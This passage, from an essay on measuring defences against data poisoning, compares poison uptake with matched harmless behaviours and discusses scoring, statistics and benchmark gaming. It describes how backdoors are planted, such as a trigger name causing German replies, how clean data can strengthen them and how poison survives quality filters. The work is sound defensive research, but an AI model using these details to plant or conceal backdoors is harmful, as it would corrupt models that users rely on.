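2. Write a harmless response that takes no more skill than the harmful one. Instead of recommending the fund, the reply might recommend a free leaflet.
3. Use the same number of examples, and mention the leaflet as many times in each reply as the poison mentions the fund.
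4. Match the lengths of the letters and replies, the position of the trigger and the recommendation, and the points in training at which the examples appear.
5. Measure the initial loss, which is how improbable the original model finds each reply before training. If the leaflet's name is much more predictable than the fund's, change it until the losses are close.
6. Surround both sets with the same ordinary letters, including some that resemble the triggered ones but lack the trigger.
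7. Grade both behaviours equally strictly, for example by looking for the exact name.

The firm then trains one copy of the model with the poison and another with the counterpart, and repeats both runs with the triggers swapped. Swapping matters because the choice of trigger can decide whether a backdoor works, as Fu and colleagues found. The firm can also train both behaviours in one run, which gives them the same learning rate and number of steps. The behaviours may interfere with each other, but probably not always. In *Homeopathic Learning*, one model learned five backdoors at once, each with its own trigger name and language.

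If the defence reduces uptake of both behaviours about equally, general weak learning is enough to explain its low attack success rate. If it reduces uptake of the poison much more than uptake of the other behaviour, the defence may be selective.

One counterpart isn't enough, because models can differ widely in which of two harmless behaviours they learn better. The researchers in *Phantom Transfer* used the same teacher to make 20,000 examples for each of two targets, Ronald Reagan and Catholicism, and trained three students on them. These are the shares of answers that named the target as a favourite:

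| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Clean-trained students scored zero on both preferences, so the differences don't come from the starting rates. If someone had used Reagan as the poison and Catholicism as its counterpart, Gemma would have seemed selectively resistant and Qwen especially vulnerable, though neither preference is obviously more harmful.

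With ten or twenty counterparts, the firm could measure the range of uptake among harmless behaviours. It would have good evidence of selectivity only if uptake of the poison fell clearly below that range.

Swapping the trigger and the response can also change how well an attack works. The same researchers planted a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. When they tried to make models favour Reagan in the context of Catholicism, the attack worked much worse. The trigger and the response therefore have to match across the runs being compared, both separately and as a pair.

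### Slowing down an undefended model

Suppose the firm's undefended model recommends the leaflet 86% of the time and the fund 41% of the time. With the defence, these figures fall to 70% and 23%. The defence has cut the harmless recommendation by less than a fifth and the harmful one by more than two-fifths, so it looks selective.

But training at half speed could have the same effect. Suppose uptake follows the learning curve *C* × (1 − e^(−*kt*)), where the ceiling *C* is 90% for both behaviours and the pace *k* is 1.0 for the leaflet and 0.2 for the fund. After three passes (*t* = 3), uptake is 86% for the leaflet and 41% for the fund. Halving both paces lowers uptake to 70% and 23%. The leaflet loses less because the model had almost finished learning it at full speed.

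A slowed baseline tests for this:

1. Train the defended model on the harmless counterpart and measure uptake.
2. Train undefended copies with fewer steps or a lower learning rate until one has the same uptake.
3. Use that setting to train an undefended copy on the poison.
4. Compare its uptake of the poison with the defended model's.

If the slowed model also recommends the fund 23% of the time, less training would have achieved as much as the defence. If the defended model recommended it only 5% of the time, slower learning of this kind couldn't explain the difference. The firm should choose the slowed setting using only the harmless results, because if it had already seen the poison results, it could pick whichever comparison it preferred.

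It also needs enough test letters to match the models. With only 50, a measured rate of 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so two models that seem to match may learn at noticeably different speeds.

Different ways of weakening training have different effects. A model whose training stops early may have learned the easy habits well and the hard ones hardly at all. One with fewer trainable parameters may never learn as much, however long it trains. The firm should therefore try several slowed baselines and test each after different lengths of training. If any baseline learns the leaflet as well as the defended model does and picks up as little of the poison, the firm could use it instead of the defence.

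### Steps, passes and the clean data around the poison

Even a small change to the data can alter several other things, and *Homeopathic Learning* shows how hard these can be to separate. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael, which it did using only numbers. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never used German with other users.

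Clean data seems to have strengthened the poison, but adding it also lengthened training. With batches of 128, ten passes over the 5,000 poisoned examples take about 400 steps, while ten passes over all 105,000 examples take 8,210. The student might have learned German from the poison alone if it had trained for 8,210 steps.

The researchers checked this by training on the poison alone for 8,210 steps, and in another test they used 100,000 different poisoned lists:

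| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Passes | Steps | Answers in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 10 | about 400 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0 | about 205 | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 7,820 | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 8,210 | 72% |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 8,204 | 84% |

With the same 5,000 lists and batch size, a poison-only run can't match the mixture in both passes and steps. Ten passes give too few steps, and 8,210 steps give too many passes, so the researchers needed both of the first two runs. Neither produced any German, so longer training can't explain the 72%. Repetition wasn't necessary either, because the student in the last row saw each list only once.

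The researchers acknowledge that they did not repeat the control for smaller amounts of clean data. Another experiment partly makes up for this. They kept the total at 30,000 lists, so every run took the same number of training steps, and varied how many were poisoned. The student answered Michael in German 59% of the time when 30% of the lists were poisoned, but never when all or none were. A second set of runs gave 37%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

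Batch size mattered too. With 500 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, the student learned no German with batches of 16, 32 or 64, even though smaller batches meant more training steps. With batches of 256, all three runs produced some German. A defence that happened to use smaller batches would therefore look resistant in this experiment. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, can have the same effect. In a similar experiment on Gemma-3, the backdoor never appeared when plain gradient descent replaced AdamW, the usual optimizer.

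They suggest that clean lists help the student work out what the German habit goes with. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with a request for numbers, so the student can't tell which of them predicts the trait. Clean requests for numbers rule out the task and leave the name. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

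Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and *c* represents how strongly it resists linking the trait to the name. The paper uses *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises *L* to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated clean examples leaves it at 3%.

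In most of the experiments, the kind of clean data mattered. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the student stopped answering in German. In a test with images, they labelled some of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 and marked them with a white patch. They put the same patch on other digits and measured how often the model classified these as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this rate from 10% to 60%, while adding the same number of other digits lowered it to 6%.

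Clean data can also weaken a poisoning attack. *Phantom Transfer* uses both open-ended training questions, such as requests for a story, and narrow ones with only a few reasonable answers. Poisoned answers to the open-ended questions were much more effective. When the researchers combined these with answers to the narrow questions, the attack worked better if the narrow answers were also poisoned than if they were clean.

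The researchers take this as evidence that the narrow questions carry some poison. But replacing clean answers with poisoned ones both adds poison and removes clean data. A reader commenting on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' informal account of the work, suggests that the clean answers counteract the poison. The attack is designed to change the model's behaviour everywhere, so any clean answer works against it. Clean data without a backdoor's rare trigger would not counteract the backdoor in the same way.

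This may explain why clean data had opposite effects in the two papers. It also means that a harmless counterpart with a trigger is a poor match for poison without one. A filter that removed only clean letters could also change the firm's attack success rate, so the firm should check what ordinary data each defence leaves.

One learning rate may not suit every model or defence, so researchers can tune it for each on separate harmless material, then use that rate for the poison, the counterpart and the clean control. They should also report results at nearby rates. In the repair experiment by Riaño and colleagues, the backdoor survived at a rate of 0.001 but disappeared at 0.003, so testing only one rate would have been misleading.

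### Learning more from some sources than others

A few experiments have compared what models learn from two kinds of material at the same dose, and they offer some evidence that models can learn selectively. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model can learn that one source is more reliable than another.

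In the experiment, made-up names stood for famous people, so "xyz" might mean Cleopatra. Some training examples defined the names, and others were questions and answers about the people, using those names. Each definition began with one of two random strings, called tags. Definitions with one tag were consistent with the answers, and definitions with the other were not. In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions, half with each tag, without any questions to show which were right.

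After training, the model was better at answering questions about new names whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions. General weak learning can't explain this, because the same model saw both kinds in the same training run.

The effect was small, but it held across 20 repetitions and tended to be stronger in larger models. It weakened as the batch size grew, but performance on all the questions also fell, so the researchers say the cause is hard to establish.

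The researchers also included a third tag that the model had never seen before. When they asked directly whom a name referred to, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source. Without the third tag, the results might have suggested that it had learned to favour the reliable one. Discounting the unreliable source doesn't explain why the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one, and the researchers have no explanation either. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag.

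An attacker could exploit this kind of selectivity by placing poison in a source that is usually reliable. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, false definitions with that tag influenced the model more than true definitions with the other tag.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, included each mathematics problem twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score is the probability the trained model gives to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gives to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

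When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters somewhat favoured the truth, scoring 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, it showed no preference for the truth, scoring 48.8%, or 49.3% after correcting for answer length.

The common method of comparing each correct solution with only the wrong one in the training data would have greatly exaggerated the model's preference for correct solutions. Krestnikov found that the model favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of these comparisons, but each problem had about 12 possible wrong answers. If a model gives 50% probability to the correct answer and splits the rest evenly among 12 wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only about 4%. The correct answer is then favoured in every comparison, even though correct and wrong answers have equal total probability.

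The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, scored only 18.6% with random errors, but much of that low score probably reflects weak learning rather than a bias toward false answers. In a clean control, which used a related set of problems with no false rule in the data, a model of that size gave correct answers only 64.1% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the largest model.

These findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes models will resist poison without help, because attackers usually teach one consistent rule. In one exception, which Krestnikov can't explain, correct answers got 55.6% when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution. In other tests, with models of up to three billion parameters, correct answers did worse when the model could learn to predict which error would appear.

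### When the harmful behaviour is harder to learn

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoned data that teaches a model to answer them has to overcome that training, but data that teaches a habit such as recommending a leaflet does not. A sceptic could therefore say that the two behaviours are never equally hard to learn, and that lower uptake of the poison is not evidence of a special ability to resist it.

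This objection doesn't matter for some purposes. A model that takes up less poison because of its safety training is still selectively resistant, and its users benefit. Matching the counterpart so closely that the model resists both equally would hide that benefit. The objection matters more to someone who wants to know what a new defence adds.

In that case, the best reply is to compare the defended model with slowed copies of the same model. They all start with the same safety training, so the poison is initially equally hard for each to learn. The leaflet only has to show that the models learn harmless material equally well, so it doesn't have to be as hard to learn as the harmful behaviour.

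Comparing the defended model with slowed copies works only if the copies are weak in the same way as the defended model. A model may need only a few large steps to stop refusing but many steps to learn a new habit. If so, a copy whose training stopped early would keep much of the poison's effect but learn much less from harmless data. Beside that copy, a defence that made every step smaller could seem to block poison in particular, even if a lower learning rate would have done just as well. Trying several slowed baselines reduces this risk but can't remove it.

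Researchers can also use counterparts that conflict with earlier training. Answering an English question in German is harmless but goes against a strong habit, as does the swapped-symbol algebra that Kaczér and colleagues used. If a defence blocks these as well as the poison, it may simply resist any large change to old habits.

In a more controlled version, researchers could create the conflict artificially by training one copy of a model to refuse questions about gardening and another to refuse questions about cooking, then using the same number of examples to teach both copies to answer both. If each copy is slower to start answering questions on the subject it was trained to refuse, the cause is the refusal training and not the subject. But brief training to refuse gardening questions is unlikely to be as firmly established as real safety training. Models may also have learned from ordinary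 text that instructions for making weapons are different from instructions for gardening.

Initial loss helps with matching but can mislead. When a model learns to comply with a harmful request, most of the difficulty may lie in the first few words, where it would normally refuse. When it learns a new file format, the difficulty may be spread over the whole answer. The two tasks could have the same average loss, and the model could still learn one much faster.

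Researchers could get a better match by using learning curves. They could teach an undefended model many harmless behaviours, keep those it learns at about the same pace as the poison, and use them to test the defence. This would not require a theory of what makes a behaviour hard to learn.

However, the results for Reagan and Catholicism suggest that the match might not carry over to another model. Draganov and colleagues say that the field cannot yet measure how hard a behaviour is to train into a model, or tell whether two attacks are equally hard. For now, these comparisons are more convincing when they test a defence on copies of one model than when they rank models with different safety training.

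## How to turn matched runs into a score

Suppose a researcher teaches one copy of a model some poison and another copy a harmless counterpart, using the same number of examples, *d*. Call the uptake of the poison *P*(*d*) and the uptake of the counterpart *B*(*d*). These lead to three scores:

| Score | How to calculate it | Result if the model treats both alike |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | *B*(*d*) − *P*(*d*) | 0 |
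| Dose ratio | Poisoned examples needed for half the poison's maximum uptake ÷ harmless examples needed for half the counterpart's | 1 |
| Change in the gap | Gap with a defence − gap without it | 0 |

All three adapt standard statistical tools, but no established benchmark uses any of them as its metric. The dose ratio comes from the study of drugs and weedkillers. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015) calls it relative potency, and some researchers call it a selectivity index. Economists call the change in the gap a difference in differences. For example, they might compare the change in wages in a state that passed a law with the change in a state that didn't.

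Most published benchmarks do not measure *B*(*d*). The standard tests that Sun and colleagues used are no substitute, because the models could already do them before the poisoned training.

### Two models and two rankings

In this invented example, models X and Y each train on 100 poisoned examples and, in a separate run, on 100 harmless ones. Before training, neither model showed the behaviour that either set teaches, so attack success rate (ASR) equals uptake of the poison.

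The dose ratio also requires runs at other doses, to measure how uptake rises with the number of examples, *d*. Suppose uptake follows the curve *d* ÷ (*d* + *h*), which reaches 50% at *h* examples and approaches 100% as *d* grows.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake of poison (ASR) | 20% | 40% |
| Uptake of counterpart | 22% | 90% |
| Gap | 2 points | 50 points |
| Poisoned examples for half the maximum | 400 | 150 |
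| Harmless examples for half the maximum | 355 | 11 |
| Dose ratio | 1.1 | 13.5 |

X ranks first by ASR, but Y ranks first by both the gap and the dose ratio. X learns the poison almost as readily as the harmless habit, while Y needs over 13 times as many poisoned examples as harmless ones to reach the same uptake.

A buyer who has to take one of the finished models as it is may still be right to choose X, which gives up 68 points of the harmless habit but avoids 20 points of the harmful one. If harm and benefit rise in proportion to these rates, X is the better choice when a harmful answer does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a useful answer does good. A harmful answer that loses a customer's savings would easily exceed that threshold.

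A buyer who controls the training can also stop it early. If this has the same effect as removing examples, Y will show the harmless habit 77% of the time when its uptake of the poison is 20%, the same as X's.

### Which dose to compare

Comparing the doses at which each behaviour reaches half its own maximum can hide a good defence. Suppose a defence caps uptake of the poison at 10%, while uptake of the counterpart can reach 90%. If both reach half their maximum after 50 examples, the dose ratio is 1, although the defence has blocked most of the poison. For yes-or-no outcomes, Ritz and colleagues recommend comparing the doses that produce a fixed response, such as 10% uptake.

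The ratio usually depends on which response the researcher picks. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* explains that, for the standard family of curves, the ratio is constant only if both curves have the same maximum and steepness. Laboratories that test medicines check for this. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, a study of a cancer drug, statisticians established that two curves had equivalent limits and slopes before estimating the relative potency. A poisoning benchmark could include the same check, or report the ratio at several levels of uptake.

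The amount of clean data should stay fixed while the dose varies, or be varied separately. In the regression model from *Homeopathic Learning*, clean data can make a backdoor much stronger, but the backdoor still requires some minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. A single curve against the poison rate would mix these two effects.

### How slow learning can widen the gap

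The change in the gap is the easiest of the three scores to misread. Take the firm whose model learns to recommend a harmless leaflet at a pace of 1.0 and the attacker's fund at a pace of 0.2, both with a ceiling of 90%. This time the undefended model trains for ten passes, and the "defence" only cuts the speed of all learning to a fifth:

| Model | Leaflet | Fund | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
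| Slowed to a fifth | 78% | 30% | 48 points |

The gap grows by 36 points only because the defence, which does not distinguish between the two behaviours, returns the model to the stage of training where they are furthest apart.

The dose ratio doesn't have this problem if the dose is the number of passes. The undefended model gets halfway to its ceiling after 0.7 passes for the leaflet and 3.5 for the fund. The slowed model takes 3.5 and 17 passes. The ratio is about 5 in both cases, so slowing all learning equally doesn't raise the score. The drawback is that each dose on the curve requires its own measurement, and often its own training run.

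### Scoring a defence against weaker training

A researcher can also avoid the problem by plotting uptake of the poison against uptake of the counterpart for the undefended model, at many training strengths. These are points on such a curve for the same firm:

| Passes, undefended | Leaflet | Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 23% |
| 3 | 86% | 41% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% |

A defence's score is how far it falls below this curve. A defence that gives 70% for the leaflet and 23% for the fund lies on the curve and scores zero. One that gives 70% and 5% scores 18 points.

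If different ways of weakening training give different curves, the defence should have to beat the lowest one at each level of harmless uptake.

The undefended model also needs as much tuning as the defence. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for helping image classifiers cope with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods across seven datasets. Much of the apparent progress in that field may therefore have come from weak baselines, and the same could easily happen with poisoning defences.

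The repair experiment by Riaño and colleagues shows why both axes are necessary. In the walking task with the full clean data, subtracting the drop in return that the red patch caused with the clean world model from the drop it caused with the poisoned one gives 933 at the lowest learning rate, 729 at the middle one and −57 at the highest. By this difference in differences, the strongest repair is easily the best, although it also ruined the clean model.

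### Effective robustness

Researchers who study image classifiers have used a similar method for years. They want to know how well a classifier handles test pictures that differ from its training pictures, but a better classifier tends to do better on any pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. The first is 80% accurate on the usual test and 75% accurate on the new pictures, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new pictures, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

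They fit a line through the results of 78 ordinary models to predict accuracy on the new pictures from accuracy on the usual test. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy the line predicts. When they applied this measure to 204 models, most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though that did not always help.

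Taori and colleagues warn that effective robustness doesn't make a technique useful, because a model can score above the line while getting worse on both tests. For example, models trained to resist deliberately altered pictures scored an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test with video frames. But those based on ResNet-50, a standard network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than the same network without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the plain change in accuracy on the new pictures. The equivalent for a poisoning defence is the plain change in ASR, which a buyer needs to see next to any matched score.

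The strongest criticism is that the result depends on the choice of the usual test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned ones. Each group seemed more robust when the reference was accuracy on the other group's data, because its accuracy there was lower and the line therefore predicted lower accuracy for it under distribution shift.

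Shi and colleagues fixed this by predicting from both tests at once. In another comparison, on pictures similar to CIFAR-10, models trained on ImageNet had seemed to beat the line by 3.9 points. With two reference tests, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points.

A single harmless counterpart could mislead in the same way, as the results for Reagan and Catholicism suggest. Predicting uptake of the poison from several counterparts should reduce the error, but fitting the prediction takes many more models.

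Other critics doubt that the line always holds. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models that scored better on the usual test scored worse on the new one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found such reversals inside popular benchmarks, sometimes in more than half of the new test pictures. Averaging over all the pictures had hidden them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, report that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship.

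The last finding complicates applying the method to poisoning. Poisoned data is noisy by design, so it would be risky to assume that all models fall on one line relating harmless learning to uptake of poison. Varying each model's training to plot a separate curve for that model avoids this assumption. Benchmarks should also report each kind of poison separately, because an average could hide a kind that better learners pick up especially well.

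### Floors, ceilings and choice of scale

If an undefended model takes up only 2% of the poison, no defence can improve on it by more than two points. Psychologists have the same problem when they study whether people who learned less also forget faster. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, nine of the 20 participants with the fewest repetitions scored zero after a week, so any faster forgetting among them might not have been visible. To leave room for change in both directions, researchers can pick a dose at which the undefended model's uptake of each behaviour is between about 20% and 80%.

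Even away from the limits, a change of ten percentage points may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. The usual alternative is log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The choice of scale can determine whether a gap grows or shrinks. When the firm's model learned at half speed for three passes, its uptake fell from 86% to 70% for the leaflet and from 41% to 23% for the fund. The gap between them grew from 45 to 47 percentage points but shrank from 2.18 to 2.06 in log-odds.

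Economists have the same difficulty with difference-in-differences, which assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, such as a new law. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that if this is true of wages in dollars, it is generally false of their logarithms. The main exception is when researchers assign the treatment at random. In a poisoning experiment, they can randomly choose which runs get the defence, but not which behaviours are harmful.

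*Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* notes that rescaling can create or remove a difference between two effects unless the effects go in opposite directions. A defence that reduces uptake of the poison and slightly raises uptake of the counterpart is therefore selective on any scale that keeps the numbers in the same order, including points and log-odds. When uptake of both falls, researchers should report results in both points and log-odds and say which scale they chose before seeing the data.

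### How many runs a comparison needs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, can produce quite different models. Researchers can't assume that better models vary less between seeds. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) compared the results of 100 seeds on each of 122 dataset variants. In forecasting, better average results went with a narrower range across seeds, but in image classification the two weren't significantly linked.

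The change in the gap is especially demanding because it combines four averages (two behaviours, each with and without the defence), and each adds its own error. If single runs have a standard deviation of *s* points, the number of runs needed for each average is about

*n* = 4 × *s*² × 7.84 ÷ (change to detect)²

The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. With *s* = 10, detecting a change of 20 points takes eight runs per average, or 32 in total. Detecting a change of ten points takes 32 runs per average, or 128 in total. Many poisoning experiments use three or five runs, so they can reliably detect only large differences unless their results vary very little. Testing each model on more prompts makes its score more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between models.

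Ratios need extra care because they become unstable when the number on the bottom is close to zero. The simplest case is *P* ÷ *B*, the share of harmless uptake that the poison reaches. Suppose each uptake in the invented example has a standard error of five points:

| Model | *P* ÷ *B* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.91 | 0.43 to 1.84 |
| Y | 0.44 | 0.33 to 0.57 |

X's uptake of the poison could be anywhere from less than half to nearly twice its uptake of the harmless habit. If its harmless uptake were 8% instead of 22%, the interval would have no upper limit. The score is therefore least certain for weak learners, which are the models it is meant to identify.

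These intervals come from Fieller's method, which Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*. Two common alternatives, the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap, always give finite limits, so they can be badly wrong when the denominator could be zero. Franz also warns against reporting only the ratios with finite intervals, because those intervals may then contain the true ratio much less often than the stated 95%. A benchmark should include models whose ratios can't be estimated precisely, and label them as such.

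### How people could game the scores

The simplest way to make a model look selective is to choose a counterpart that is easy to learn. Almost any model will learn to end its letters with "Kind regards" sooner than it learns to recommend an obscure fund, so the gap between the two runs will be large whether or not the model resists poison. Whoever runs the benchmark should choose the counterparts, use several, and publish how quickly an undefended model learns each one.

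A developer could also tune a defence to recognise the benchmark's poison. A filter that deletes every letter mentioning the fund would score perfectly, with no uptake of the poison and normal uptake of the leaflet, but it would not stop poison about a different fund. To guard against this kind of tuning, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tests each fix on a second benchmark, where the model can fail in the same way but on different material. For example, it tests a fix for power-seeking on games that were not used to develop the fix. A poisoning benchmark could similarly keep some triggers, planted behaviours and writing styles secret. It should also keep some counterparts secret, since a developer could otherwise teach the model those habits in advance.

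Real attackers will also change their poison once they know about a defence. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, designed to look like good training data, with 1,900 clean ones. In one version, 85 of the 100 survived the heaviest filtering, which removed 90% of the data, so the poison's share rose from 5% to more than 40%. A high score against fixed poison is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who can study it.

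The attacker may also add more poison. With 1,000 examples of each kind instead of 100, Y's uptake of the poison rises from 40% to 87%, and its gap shrinks from 50 points to 12. Its dose ratio is still 13.5, which is correct but doesn't help its users much. A more useful number for them is how many poisoned examples it takes to reach an uptake rate they could not accept. If that rate is 10%, the attacker needs 44 examples for X but only 17 for Y.

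### What a benchmark report should state

- the dose, as a number of examples, a share of the data and a number of passes, along with the amount and kind of clean data
- the scores of the no-learning baseline and the clean control
- uptake of the poison and of each counterpart, separately and at several doses, before any combined score
- who chose the counterparts, and how quickly an undefended model learns them
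- the undefended model's results at different training strengths, and how much tuning it received compared with the defence
- the number of training runs, the spread between them, an interval for each score and the scale used
- results on poison that the defence's developers had not seen, and against an attacker who knows how the defence works
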